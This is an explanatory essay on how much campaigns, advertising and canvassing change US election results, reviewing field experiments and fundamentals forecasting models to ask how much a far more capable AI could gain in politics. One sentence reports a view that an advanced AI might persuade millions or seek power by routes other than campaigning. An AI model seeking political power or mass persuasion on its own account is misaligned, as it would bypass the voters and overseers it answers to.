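# How Much Political Skill Can Change: Campaign Effects, Election Fundamentals and AI Persuasion

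## What it means for skill to matter little or much in politics

Election campaigns employ strategists, pollsters, advertisers and canvassers to win votes, and political scientists have spent more than eighty years trying to measure how many votes this work wins. In United States general elections, the number may be close to zero. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) estimates that campaign contact and advertising have an average effect of zero on which candidate voters choose. Other researchers predict results fairly well from the fundamentals, which are conditions largely fixed before the campaign starts, such as economic growth, incumbency, presidential approval and party loyalty.

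If the best human campaigners barely move votes, how much could a far more intelligent AI gain? Some writers infer that it would gain very little, while others think the human record is a poor guide. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because "skill matters little" can describe several different situations.

Skill in this debate means ability at the political task itself, and success is an unreliable measure of it. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, recalls telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. That person asked whether Donald Trump was then the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Presidents achieve a great deal because of their office, whatever their ability.

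### Steep and flat returns

Returns to skill are how much more an actor achieves for each increase in ability. They are steep if the gain is large and flat if it is small. A skill ceiling is the level of performance beyond which more ability adds almost nothing.

Noughts and crosses has a low ceiling on skill. A child who has learned when to block can force a draw against any opponent, including any future computer. In chess, extra skill keeps improving results for much longer. If the stronger player's Elo rating is D points higher, the weaker player's expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)), so for large gaps every further 400 points cuts it about tenfold. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal calculates that a player rated about 1100 has a 1 in 500 chance of beating a master rated 2200, a 1 in 24,000 chance against Magnus Carlsen at 2853, and a 1 in 1.3 million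 chance against the program Stockfish 14, at about 3549. The gap of about 700 points between Carlsen and Stockfish shows that even the best human player was far below the ceiling.

Even in chess, though, the result also depends on the starting position. titotal, an amateur, played against Stockfish after removing some of the engine's pieces. titotal won nine games out of ten when Stockfish had no queen, but took about fifty games to get a first win when it was missing only a rook. titotal concluded that some imbalance of resources will always be too large for intelligence to overcome.

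That is probably right, but later results put the point further out than the experiment suggested. Volunteers have tuned versions of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, to play at a handicap. The Spectator Australia's *Man and machine* (2025) reported that one of them beat the world number two, Hikaru Nakamura, 14–2 in online blitz while a knight down. Another gives up its queen for one enemy knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) puts its score at over 86 per cent in the first 300 games of a blitz challenge against strong titled players. The organisers then allowed more time per move, and still only one grandmaster, Jeffery Xiong, finished ahead, by 20 to 14. Stockfish assumes that its opponent will find the best reply, which leaves it little to aim for in a lost position. The handicap engine heads for blocked positions, where people struggle to use their extra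 material. Larry Kaufman, who runs the bots, expects their results to get worse with each minute added to the clock.

### A model of the vote

An election also has a starting position, and it has luck. A simple equation keeps the parts separate:

V = F + b(sA − sB) + e

Side A's share of the vote, in percentage points, can be written as V = F + b(sA − sB) + e. F is the share that the fundamentals would give A if the two sides were equally skilled and nothing unexpected happened. sA and sB are the skill of the two sides, and b is the return to skill, meaning the points of vote share that one extra unit of skill adds. The unit is arbitrary; here it is the difference between an average professional campaign and a very good one. The last term, e, is chance, such as a scandal or a storm on polling day. If F is 52, b is 0.5, A is one unit more skilled than B and bad luck lowers A's share by one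 point, then V = 52 + 0.5 − 1 = 51.5.

Suppose now that an observer looks at many elections and finds that the better campaign hardly ever seems to change the result. One explanation is a small b. If a unit of skill buys a tenth of a point, an AI ten units better than its opponent gains a single point, which is a poor return on an enormous advantage. The equation also flatters the AI by drawing a straight line. If politics has a skill ceiling, b falls towards zero as skill rises, and the last several units buy nothing at all. (It could also rise, if greater ability opens up methods that no human campaign can use. Data on human campaigns give b only for the human range.)

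The same record would appear if b were large and the two sides were evenly matched. Parties hire from the same pool of consultants and copy each other's methods, so the skill gap, sA − sB, may be near zero in every contest studied. A side that gained a large lead in skill would then benefit a lot. If b were two points, an AI that gave one side a three-unit lead would add six points to its share, until the other side had the same AI. Election results alone cannot distinguish this case from the previous one, because skill affects them only through the product of b and the gap.

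Alternatively, the fundamentals may far outweigh everything else. A party that gains six points through skill still loses, 46 to 54, if it starts at 40 per cent, but wins if it starts at 48. An AI would then decide close contests and leave safe seats unchanged, so its influence would depend on how many contests are close and how well it targets them. It might also try to change F, which the equation treats as given, for instance by finding the party a more popular candidate or policy. Kalla and Broockman expressly exclude candidates' qualities and positions from their finding.

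When e is large, skill improves the odds without settling the result. In an even race (F = 50), superior skill might be worth two points. If chance follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the more skilled side then wins about 98 per cent of the time. If the standard deviation is four points, it wins about 69 per cent of the time. At 69 per cent, an actor contesting many elections can expect to win most of them, but one that needs to win a particular election still faces a serious risk of losing. Some of what looks like chance may be ignorance that a better forecaster could reduce.

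The three main positions in the debate differ over these quantities. Some writers hold that politics has a low ceiling, with a small b and an e that nobody can do much about. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Asia Times, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because human forecasters are already close to the limit set by "irreducible error". A second group replies that skill is valuable but its effect is hidden, because competent opponents cancel each other out. A third group argues that the range of human skill is a poor guide to what an advanced AI could do, since it could persuade better than any person, talk to millions of voters at once for very little money, or seek power by routes other than campaigning.

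### The idea of minimal effects

The finding that campaigns and media change few people's votes, known as minimal effects, goes back to a study of the 1940 presidential race between Franklin Roosevelt and Wendell Willkie. For *The People's Choice*, Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet (1968, first published 1944) followed voters in Erie County, Ohio, through the campaign. According to Lowery and De Fleur's *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*, interviewers questioned a panel of 600 people every month from May to November. They also questioned three matched groups of 600 once each, to check whether repeated interviews were changing the panel's minds, and found few differences.

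More than half of the voters had chosen a candidate by May, before the parties had nominated anyone, and the campaign mainly gave them reasons to keep to that choice. It "activated" about another 14 per cent, bringing undecided people round to the candidate their background already favoured. Only about 8 per cent switched from one candidate to the other. The researchers also built an index from social and economic status, religion, and residence in town or country, in effect an early measure of fundamentals for individual voters. Among voters with the most strongly Republican scores, 74 per cent voted Republican, compared with 17 per cent of those with the most strongly Democratic scores.

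If the eight per cent who switched had all gone the same way, the margin between the candidates would have moved by sixteen points, so the effect on the margin depends heavily on how evenly they switched. A more serious limitation is that everyone in Erie County lived through the same campaign, so the panel study could not show how they would have voted without it.

Joseph Klapper turned such results into a general account of the media. Klapper (1957), in *What We Know About the Effects of Mass Communication*, cites reinforcement as roughly ten times as common as conversion in Erie County, and nine times as common in a study of Elmira, New York, in 1948. He argued that media work through "mediating factors". People seek out messages that suit them, interpret and remember them selectively, and belong to groups whose members share their opinions and make those opinions hard to change. He thought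 media bring about change mostly when these factors are inactive or themselves push towards change, which leaves considerable room for persuasion in unusual conditions. Papacharissi, in *Uses and Gratifications*, reads Klapper's 1960 book, *The Effects of Mass Communication*, as pointing towards indirect and long-term effects. Students took a blunter lesson from the book, according to Seymour-Ure (1996), who taught from it in Britain and remembers in *Speaking Volumes* that "reinforcement, not change!" ran through countless essays like a chant.

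In the 1970s researchers challenged the view that the media have little effect on voters. In 1972 Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw published a test of the idea that news coverage influences which issues the public considers important, which they called agenda setting. Even a voter whom no broadcast has ever converted may judge the candidates on crime instead of wages because crime has led the news for a month, and that can favour one of them. In *Media Sociology*, Gitlin complained that Lazarsfeld's school had looked for specific, measurable, short-term effects on individuals and then concluded that the media were not very important. Simonson, in *The Rise and Fall of the Limited Effects Model*, argues that the critics of the 1970s and 1980s partly invented the doctrine they were attacking, but their substantive point still holds. In terms of the equation, agenda setting looks more like a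 change in F than a return on any one message, and a study of a single leaflet or phone call would miss it.

### What the experiments measure

Erie County had no group of voters whom the campaign had left alone. A field experiment, which is a randomised trial carried out in real life, comes close to supplying one. Canvassers visit some households, picked at random, and skip others. The opposing campaign does not know which households are which, so its leaflets and advertisements reach both groups alike, and the difference between the groups isolates the effect of one side's visits.

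A survey experiment makes the same comparison inside a questionnaire, where researchers pay participants to see a message or hold a conversation. Participants concentrate because they are paid to, they hear no opposing side, and researchers often ask for their opinions straight afterwards. Kalla and Broockman think that effects obviously shrink outside such settings and that the only open question is by how much. The answer matters for AI because much of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from survey experiments.

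Neither kind of trial measures b directly if it compares contact with no contact. A zero effect in a canvassing trial means that canvassers at their present level of skill achieve nothing by canvassing. The effect of better canvassers has to be inferred, though a trial that compared strong persuaders with weak ones would come closer to measuring it.

Researchers report effects in two units. A percentage point measures change in a share or on a scale from 0 to 100, so a candidate who goes from 50 to 52 per cent has gained two points. A standard deviation measures change relative to how widely opinions are spread. If the standard deviation of an attitude scale is 25 points, a shift of five points is 0.2 standard deviations. A shift in attitude does not always change a vote. Someone whose rating of a candidate rises from 20 to 30 out of 100 will most likely still vote for the other one.

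Persuasion changes whom or what a person supports, and mobilisation changes whether the person votes. In a two-candidate race, a voter who switches from B to A moves the margin by two votes, while a supporter of A who would otherwise have stayed at home moves it by one. Kalla and Broockman's estimate of zero is for persuasion, and they accept that campaigns can raise turnout.

Finally, campaigns never reach many of the people they try to contact. Suppose a campaign assigns 10,000 voters to receive a visit, canvassers find 2,000 of them at home, and the conversations raise support among those 2,000 by five points. The campaign gains 100 supporters, or one point across all 10,000 voters. This one point is the intent-to-treat effect, the average effect of being assigned a message, whether or not it arrives. Dividing it by the share of voters reached, one fifth, gives the effect per person reached,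 which is five points. The campaign could double its one-point gain by being twice as persuasive or by finding twice as many people at home. Kalla and Broockman used the effect per person reached where the studies allowed, so unanswered doors don't fully explain their estimate of zero.

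## Experiments on canvassing, mail and advertising

To reach their estimate of zero, Kalla and Broockman first did a meta-analysis of 40 field experiments and natural experiments in which American campaigns had sent letters, made phone calls, knocked on doors or bought advertisements. A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies and gives more weight to the precise ones. The older evidence on doorstep conversations was thin, so they then ran nine new studies with Working America, a canvassing organisation affiliated with the trade union federation AFL-CIO.

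### Contact close to election day

The older studies found that contacting voters in the last two months before a general election had an average effect of 0.13 percentage points on vote share. The 95 per cent confidence interval, meaning the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from −0.29 to 0.55. Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that contact wins over one voter in 800, and the most optimistic rate they consider consistent with the evidence is one in 175. In a state with five million voters, a campaign that reached half of them would gain about 3,100 converts at the best-guess rate and 14,300 at the optimistic one. Each convert moves the margin by two votes, so even the optimistic rate would change the margin by less than 0.6 points, enough to decide only a very close race.

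One very large mailing experiment, with an estimate of 0.01 points, supplies about 70 per cent of the weight in this average, judging by the widths of the published intervals. The average's narrow interval therefore comes mostly from evidence about mail. Eight older studies of phone calls and visits averaged minus two points, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 1.7. Personal contact might therefore have had any effect from a loss of about five points to a gain of about one.

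The Working America studies were far more precise. The organisation first invited voters by post to take paid online surveys on dozens of subjects, so that they would not connect later questions about candidates with a canvasser's visit. Canvassers then visited the people who had signed up. They delivered a political script at some doors and a placebo script that opened the same way at others. The researchers compared only voters who had come to the door. In the political version, the canvasser asked which issue mattered most to the voter, explained that the group did not belong to any party, and described the candidates' records on that issue.

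In Kalla and Broockman's experiments in Ohio, North Carolina, Florida and Missouri, personal contact in the last two months of the 2016 campaign had an average effect of −0.005 standard deviations (standard error 0.020), or about a quarter of a point in the wrong direction, give or take two points. When they combined their late-campaign studies with older ones on personal contact, the average effect was 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66.

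Working America's canvassers had no measurable effect on candidate choice near a general election, even though they were more skilled than average. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, they had raised support for their candidate by about 11 points. In North Carolina in 2016, they raised turnout by nearly two points, 43 per cent more than a typical doorstep drive achieves. This is fairly direct evidence that greater skill does not make canvassers more effective at persuading voters near a general election, at least within the human range of skill.

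### Early contact and its decay

Campaign contact shows larger effects when it happens early and researchers measure the result immediately. In the older studies, contact more than two months before a general election had an average immediate effect of 2.13 points, with an interval that just includes zero (−0.20 to 4.45). Excluding one study that tested seven kinds of advertising and mail and found little effect, the average is 3.16 points (1.34 to 4.99). Where researchers measured again later, the average had fallen to −0.59 points.

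Kalla and Broockman found four studies that followed this change over time. The table shows effects in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Campaign | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Late contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislative races | 3.0 (1.0) | −0.7 (2.1) | 1.6 (2.2) |
| Television, Texas governor | 5.4 (1.7) | −0.2 (1.4) | 1.2 (1.8) |
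| Canvassing, Ohio Senate | 5.9 (2.4) | −0.2 (3.0) | −0.8 (2.1) |
| Canvassing, Washington state legislature | 5.8 (2.4) | 1.9 (3.4) | no trial |

Early gains shrank in all four campaigns, which is good evidence that effects decay. The evidence that late contact fails from the outset is weaker. Kalla and Broockman report a statistically significant difference between the early and late effects only in Ohio, and the difference between the mail estimates, 3.0 points early and 1.6 late, could easily be due to chance. Selection may also exaggerate the pattern, because all four studies began with a significant early result, and results that are partly luck tend to shrink when measured again. Working America's earliest Ohio experiment, in June 2016, had no effect on the Senate race even at the start.

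The Texas experiment is harder to explain in this way because it measured opinion daily. For *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues worked with Governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign in January 2006, when it had about $2 million of television and radio advertising to place. They randomly assigned when the television advertisements would start in 18 media markets and how heavily they would run. Interviewers telephoned about 1,000 registered voters a day, without mentioning the advertisements.

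According to *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, J-PAL's summary of the study, Perry's standing was 4.73 points higher in weeks when the advertisements ran. Their effect the following week was −0.17 points. The heaviest schedule raised his standing by about six points while it ran, and radio had no significant effect. J-PAL calculates that maximum exposure cost about $3 million a week, or less than $5 for each voter persuaded, but the effect had disappeared before the March primary, eight months ahead of the general election.

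Gerber and colleagues think such rapid decay points to priming. An advertisement that primes voters brings something to mind, such as pride in Texas, and they judge the governor by it until they think of something else. Under the rival theory, on-line processing, people adjust a running opinion of a candidate and then forget why, so the change in opinion would remain after they had forgotten the message.

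Because the effects of persuasion fade, campaigns have a reason to save their money for the final days. But if the late results in the table are right, voters are hard to persuade by then. Earlier advertising can persuade them, but the effect fades before they vote.

### Finding voters who can be persuaded

Three late-campaign studies did find significant effects. In each, the campaign had worked unusually hard to choose its audience and faced an unusual opponent. Kalla and Broockman warn that all three results could be flukes, which is reasonable given the many null results from other studies.

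Before the 2008 Senate election in Oregon, Todd Rogers and David Nickerson worked with a group that supported abortion rights. The group surveyed voters and identified those who shared its position, many of whom did not realise that the Republican incumbent did not consistently support abortion rights. It then wrote to these voters to correct the mistake, and support for the incumbent's opponent rose by 3.9 points (confidence interval 1.2 to 6.6). The method depends on voters having a false belief about something they care about and answering a survey, which most people don't do.

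The other two cases come from Working America, which used its own experiments to choose whom to visit. In North Carolina, its canvassers left flyers attacking the Republican governor over a law restricting which toilets transgender people could use, and over the money the law had cost the state. Black voters appeared to respond well, but white voters appeared to turn against the Democrat, which the organisation had not expected. It removed many white voters from its lists and continued canvassing. In Ohio, it estimated which kinds of voter had responded to its early conversations about the presidential race and concentrated on them.

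In *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, Kalla and Broockman estimate that this method gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race, and 9.3 more in another state's Senate race, than "blind" targeting based on polls, experience and intuition would have. The gain therefore includes votes that the organisation would otherwise have lost by visiting people who reacted badly.

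The academic paper's estimates for the redirected canvassing are more modest. In Ohio's presidential race, support for Hillary Clinton rose by 2.75 points among the voters whom canvassers reached, but the average over the presidential and Senate races in both states was only about one point, with a standard error of about one point. These estimates also rest on a weaker design. The researchers compared changes in opinion among voters who had received a visit with changes among those who had not, and assumed that both groups' opinions would have changed by the same amount without the visits.

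Still, this result is the clearest sign in the canvassing evidence that a more capable campaign can do better in a general election. The organisation improved by learning which voters not to visit as well as which to visit. It learned this from large, expensive experiments run months in advance, and even then it found persuadable groups in only some of the races.

A candidate's own visits might also be an exception. In one general-election experiment, candidates who knocked on doors themselves gained an estimated 21 points, but the interval ran from almost zero to 41 points. Kalla and Broockman mention smaller effects in later trials in Britain and Italy. A candidate can also visit only a limited number of homes.

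### Advertising in 2016 and 2020

Campaigns spend a large share of their money on television and online advertisements, but Kalla and Broockman had few trials of either. In *The small effects of political advertising are small* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested presidential advertisements as the 2016 campaign released them. Over 29 weeks, they ran 59 survey experiments with 49 advertisements and 34,000 people. Some participants watched one or two campaign advertisements, others watched one for car insurance, and all then rated the candidates.

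On average, an advertisement moved its target's rating by 0.049 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, though the latter effect was not statistically significant. These were survey experiments, so a single viewing at home probably has a smaller effect.

The researchers mainly tested whether the small average effect hid large effects on particular people or from particular advertisements, and they found little sign that it did. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded alike, as did people in battleground states and elsewhere, and attacks worked about as well as praise. The effect on vote choice varied between experiments with a standard deviation of two points. That rules out very large effects, but some advertisements could still be several times as effective as the average one. The variation alone doesn't show whether anyone can identify those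 advertisements in advance.

In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, Meta replaced all political advertisements in the feeds of a random group on each platform with other advertisements. This removed both sides' political advertising on a platform at once, whereas a typical trial adds one message to a busy campaign. The average Facebook user in the control group saw 23 political advertisements a week.

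Removing political advertisements from Facebook and Instagram had no detectable effect on candidate choice, turnout, political knowledge, polarisation or donations. On both platforms, Allcott and colleagues could rule out changes larger than 0.024 standard deviations in Trump's favourability and about 0.7 percentage points in turnout. However, nearly half of the presidential advertisements on Facebook were requests for donations and about a quarter were meant to persuade, and each party's advertisements went mainly to its own supporters.

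Advertising can also be worth the money despite a null result of this kind. Under the broader of two definitions of a presidential advertisement, the Facebook estimate is 14 net votes for every $1,000 a party spent, with an interval from slightly below zero to 30. Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti's observational estimate for television is six votes per $1,000, well inside that range. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the effect on the election was minimal at best, but the advertisements were cheap enough that a very small effect could have justified the spending.

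### Why voters are hard to move

Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that most American voters already agree with their party on the issues they care about. These voters can rely on the party label, and learning more about the candidate usually supports the same choice. Kalla and Broockman therefore predict more persuasion when voters can't use party labels to choose. In ballot measure campaigns, the average effect was 3.23 points, with an interval from 1.44 to 5.03. Nearly all of the ballot measure and primary contests they examined were competitive, so competition alone does not rule out persuasion.

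For primaries they report an average effect of 4.51 points and call the effects clear, but the interval, from −1.40 to 10.42, includes zero, and several of the largest estimates come from very imprecise studies. The Philadelphia result is better evidence. However, Coppock and colleagues found no advantage for primary advertisements. General-election advertisements moved candidates' ratings slightly more, though the difference could have been chance. The evidence that party labels matter is therefore much firmer for ballot measures than for primaries.

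Voters may also be hard to persuade because they already know a lot. By November they have heard most of what a campaign could tell them about a presidential candidate. This can look just like party loyalty, since in both cases messages don't change voters' minds. In *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?*, Broockman and Kalla (2023) tried to separate the two explanations with four survey experiments during the 2020 presidential race, showing 113,742 people messages for or against Donald Trump and Joe Biden. If loyalty were the whole explanation, it should not matter much which candidate a message was about. If people learn roughly as Bayesians do, giving new evidence less weight the more they already have, messages about Biden should work better, because voters knew less about him than about Trump, the sitting president.

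Messages about Biden moved people more. Loyalty may still matter, but it cannot explain that difference. The Ohio canvassers saw a similar pattern in August 2016. Their conversations covered both the Senate and presidential races, and immediately afterwards support for the Democratic Senate candidate had risen by about six points, while support for Clinton had hardly changed. In the Niskanen Center interview *When information about candidates persuades voters*, Kalla says that as the election approaches, what people already believe swamps each additional fact.

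Rival messages cannot cancel out the effect of a contact in a randomised trial, but they can make the contact redundant. An advertisement that works by making voters think about the economy adds nothing if both parties and the news are already focused on the economy. This would explain why priming works in January but not in October.

A more eloquent speaker would gain little if voters follow a party label whatever they hear. But if the obstacle is what voters already know, a campaign could still persuade them with new and relevant facts, as the letters in Oregon seem to have done. The effect of skill would then depend largely on how often such facts exist.

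### Getting supporters to vote

Campaigns change turnout more reliably than they change which candidate people choose, and the best-known turnout experiment shows that better technique can greatly increase the effect. Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer, in *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (2008), studied 180,000 households in Michigan before the August 2006 primary. Some received one of four letters. A letter that appealed to civic duty raised turnout by 1.8 percentage points. A letter that listed which household members and neighbours had voted in past elections, and promised an updated list after the primary, raised it by 8.1 points, from 29.7 to 37.8 per cent.

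Changing the letter's wording made the effect more than four times as large, for about the same printing and postage cost. Kalla and Broockman cite this work as a reason for cautious optimism about persuasion too, because researchers once thought such contact could achieve little. So far, persuasion in general elections has not improved by a comparable amount.

Turnout in a presidential race is harder to shift. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) studied an $8.9 million online campaign against Trump by Acronym, a left-leaning organisation, in five battleground states. People in the treatment group received an average of 754 advertisements over eight months in 2020. Overall turnout changed by −0.06 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.12. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people whom a statistical model classed as leaning towards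 Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those it classed as leaning towards Trump.

If everyone in those two groups voted as the model predicted, the changes in turnout gave Biden roughly 3,000 net votes, a poor result for a campaign of that size. The researchers could not observe how people voted, so this estimate excludes any voters whom the advertisements converted.

Recent trials of letters and postcards also point to modest gains that are hard to repeat. Vote Forward, an organisation whose volunteers write to voters, ran all 53 of its main 2024 letter campaigns as randomised trials. In its report, *2024 General Election*, it concedes that effects are hard to produce or measure in presidential years, and increasingly so as voters receive more messages. In its *2025 Results*, which cover nearly a million voters in a quieter year, letters still raised turnout. They worked best when the message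 was new or the recipient had not had a letter recently, and repeated letters appeared to lose their effect. In *Several null results from recent postcard experiments*, Ray (2025) describes sending postcards in 2024 to Republicans who seldom vote, to try to lower their turnout and loosen their ties to the party. The postcards did neither to any meaningful degree.

For a campaign with a fixed number of canvassers, mobilisation still looks like a better use of their time than persuasion. Working America raised turnout by two points in North Carolina, which would yield two net votes per 100 conversations if all the additional voters supported its candidate. Persuasion at the average rate of 0.58 points would yield about 1.2, since each convert also takes a vote from the opponent. But a party eventually runs out of supporters who would otherwise stay at home, and a party well behind in a state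 could not win on turnout alone.

### How much the trials could have missed

Most field experiments measure the effect of one more contact on people already in the middle of a campaign. Aggarwal and colleagues quote a pollster who compares this to giving one group a single potato chip and checking whether their health has changed. Many tiny effects could add up to an effect that no single trial would detect.

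The objection that these experiments test only small additions to a campaign has some force, though less than it once had. Acronym's program delivered 754 advertisements per person, and Allcott and colleagues removed all the political ads participants would have seen on a platform. In the Working America studies, the vast majority of voters in competitive races had no other persuasive visit. But television, news coverage and the candidates' own speeches continued in all of these trials. Kalla and Broockman suggest that a party committee could choose at random which districts receive its help, or which strategy it follows in each. That would come closer to measuring the effect of a whole campaign.

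Trials with small samples can also miss real effects. *Does digital advertising affect vote choice?* (Coppock, Green and Porter, 2022) reports a 2018 trial in Florida that spent $60,000 on pro-Democratic Facebook and Instagram advertisements about gun control in randomly chosen postcode areas. Official election results showed an effect of −0.04 points on the Democratic share, with a standard error of 0.85. The trial had only a 21 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of one point. Combining it with three earlier trials, none of which had found a significant effect by itself, gave a best estimate of a 0.7-point gain, give or take 0.4.

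Other features of the research probably make campaigns look more effective than they are. Nickerson and Rogers (2020) argue in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think* that experiments isolate one message from the noise of real politics, or test it when people are not yet thinking as partisans. This criticism applies most to survey experiments and little to trials like Working America's, which used real canvassers in the last weeks of a real campaign.

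The country may matter more than any of this. J-PAL's *The Impact of Personal Conversations on Voter Behavior in France* describes a 2012 experiment covering 5.02 million voters, in which Socialist Party canvassers visited only some precincts. The visits did not change turnout, but they raised the Socialist presidential candidate's share of the vote, and much of the gain lasted into later elections. Both results are the reverse of the American pattern. Party labels may guide French voters less because they have more than two serious parties to choose from, though the experiment does not test that explanation. The French results show that brief conversations can win lasting votes in a presidential election, so the zero effect on vote choice found in American experiments cannot be a general limit on what talking to voters achieves.

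## How well the economy and party loyalty predict elections

American voters rarely change sides because of a campaign leaflet or visit, yet governing parties gain and lose millions of votes from one election to the next. Forecasters try to predict these swings from a few numbers available months before election day. The more accurate their forecasts are, the less candidates and campaigns can affect the result.

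### Building a forecast

A fundamentals model is an equation fitted to past elections. For each election, the researcher records how well the governing party did and a few earlier conditions, such as income growth. Regression then chooses a weight for each condition to minimize the total squared error between the equation's predictions and the actual results. To make a forecast, the researcher puts this year's conditions into the equation.

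Gerald Kramer published an influential early version in 1971. He studied elections to the US House of Representatives from 1896 to 1964 and estimated that a 10 per cent fall in real income per head would reduce the vote share of the president's party by four or five points. Ray Fair applied the approach to presidential elections in 1978 and found that growth in the election year mattered, while earlier growth added little. Douglas Hibbs's "Bread and Peace" model has two predictors: growth in real disposable income per head over the whole presidential term, with more weight on recent quarters, and American military deaths in foreign wars.

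Alan Abramowitz's "Time for Change" model combines economic growth in the second quarter of the election year with two political predictors: the president's popularity and whether the president's party has held the White House for more than one term.

The political scientist Seth Masket published a similar equation for midterm elections, when voters choose the House and about a third of the Senate halfway through a president's term. Masket, in *GOP on track for a thumpin*, used midterms since 1950 to estimate the change in House seats for the president's party:

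Seat change = −49.9 + 5.3 × growth + 1.2 × approval − 0.2 × seats held

Growth is the percentage rise in real disposable income per person from the second quarter of the year before the election to the first quarter of the election year. Approval is the percentage of Americans who approve of the president around Labor Day, in early September. The last term is there because a party with more seats has more to lose.

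In spring 2026, Donald Trump's approval was 39 per cent, the Republicans held 218 seats, and income growth was 0.4 per cent. With these values, the equation gives −49.9 + 2.1 + 46.8 − 43.6, a Republican loss of about 45 seats. Masket, in *Democrats are still likely to flip the House, but it's close*, reported a figure of 46 and called it "wildly out of line with other predictions". In November the Democrats won at least 258 seats, a gain of 44 with four races still undecided, according to ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026).

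The forecast was almost exactly right, but the same equation fails badly for 2022. Joe Biden's approval was then in the low forties and the Democrats held about 220 seats, which implies a loss of more than 40 seats even before counting that year's steep fall in real incomes, but they lost nine. The 2026 forecast also left out the new district boundaries that several states had drawn, mostly to the Republicans' advantage, so some of its errors may have cancelled out.

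Growth also contributed very little to the 2026 forecast. An extra percentage point of growth is worth about five seats, and ten points of approval are worth twelve. The forecast depended mainly on the president's unpopularity, which the economy only partly explains. In *What Predicts Midterm Election Results?* (Grossmann 2026), the political scientist Carlos Algara goes further and finds that economic statistics have no independent effect at midterms.

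### Rewarding and punishing governments

The usual explanation for these patterns is retrospective voting, or judging a government by its results instead of comparing the parties' promises. This demands little of voters, because someone who has never read a manifesto still knows whether the family budget has become tighter and can vote against the party in power. Tien and Lewis-Beck (2026) apply this idea in *Political Economy Forecasts*, treating midterms as referendums on the performance of the president's party.

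Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels doubt that voters judge a government's record well. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), they argue that voters respond to income growth in the months before an election, largely forget the rest of the term, and punish governments for events nobody in office could have prevented. Their best-known case is a series of shark attacks off New Jersey in the summer of 1916, which they estimate reduced President Woodrow Wilson's vote share in the state's beach counties by about three percentage points in that year's election. They attribute millions of lost votes in other elections to droughts and floods.

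The shark example is weak. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall re-examined it in 2018, using more than a century of data on shark attacks across the United States, and found little sign that attacks affect presidential elections. They also found that the New Jersey result depended on how the analyst set up the comparison. The evidence that voters have short memories is better, since Fair had found much the same pattern decades earlier. But Hibbs's model, which counts growth over the whole term, also fits past elections well, so it is hard to tell from a few elections how far back voters look.

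If Achen and Bartels are right that voters have short memories, a government can gain votes by timing growth to arrive shortly before an election, which takes skill or at least control of the budget. A government can do much less about votes it loses because of a drought.

A party also loses votes after a long spell in office. *Introduction to Forecasting the 2024 US Elections* calls this one of the main lessons of the forecasting literature and cites William Mayer's observation that voters "cut some slack" to a party after four years but are much less forgiving after eight. Since the Second World War, the president's party has won seven of nine elections after one term in office and two of ten after a longer spell (Abramowitz 2024, *Time for Change Model Predicts Close Election with Slight Edge for Kamala Harris*). Abramowitz's model includes this pattern but doesn't explain it. Blame may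 build up over time, or voters may just want the other side to have a turn.

Party loyalty limits how far any of these forces can move the result. In the 2024 exit polls, roughly 95 per cent of people who identified with one of the two main parties voted for its candidate. If 90 of every 100 voters were committed, 45 to each side, the other ten would have to split seven to three to produce a result of 52 to 48. A small swing in the national vote can therefore reflect a lopsided split among the few voters open to changing sides.

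LSE (2014) calls such long-term loyalties "internal" fundamentals and short-term forces "external" ones. In the study it describes, noneconomic factors dominate when the campaign begins, and the economy becomes more important as election day approaches. Andrew Gelman and Gary King have argued that the campaigns themselves bring the economy to voters' attention during those months.

### Errors in presidential forecasts

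*Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) averages the published fundamentals forecasts for each presidential election from 1992 to 2020. The table compares the error of that average with the error of guessing an even split between the two main parties. Both errors are in percentage points of the two-party vote, which leaves out minor candidates.

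| Election | Number of forecasts | Error of their average | Error of a 50–50 guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 6 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| 1996 | 12 | 1.4 | 4.7 |
| 2000 | 9 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| 2004 | 15 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| 2008 | 16 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| 2012 | 12 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 2016 | 10 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 2020 | 10 | 0.1 | 2.3 |

The forecasts were closer than the guess in six of the eight elections, but their mean error was only slightly smaller, at 2.1 points against 2.3, because they greatly overestimated Al Gore's vote in 2000. Much of their apparent accuracy therefore comes from party loyalty, which has kept every recent election close to even. However, the guess doesn't predict a winner, and it would have been far less accurate in the landslides of 1964, 1972 and 1984.

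Averaging also hides the errors of individual models, because a forecast that is too high cancels one that is too low. In 2012, Hibbs's equation predicted that Barack Obama would win 47.5 per cent of the two-party vote, but he won 52 per cent.

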